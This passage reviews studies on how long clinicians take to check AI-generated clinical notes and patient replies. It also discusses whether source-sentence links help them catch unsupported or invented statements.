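Careful checking can use up the time that a draft saves. *For the record* cites a simulation in which clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each note. In *CARE*'s study, reviews without highlights took 8.4 seconds per source sentence. At that pace, the private discharge records in the same paper, which average 358 sentences, would take about 50 minutes each. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that researchers who analysed 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors concluded that editing a generated reply to a patient may take longer than writing one.

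Showing the evidence beside the generated text may make checking easier but not faster. In a pilot reported in *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed 24 generated reports that had charts of the patient's data next to the matching text. They found the layout useful for finding information, but the reviews took as long as before because they still had to verify everything they would be responsible for. The pilot did not measure how many errors the physicians caught.

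There appears to be no published comparison of how many unsupported statements clinicians catch with and without links to source sentences. Links should help most with a statement that has one clear source, such as a creatinine value. They are less useful for an invented detail, which has no source sentence to link to. A link to a related sentence that doesn't support the detail, like the stent citation in the ArchEHR-QA sample answer, could make it look verified.
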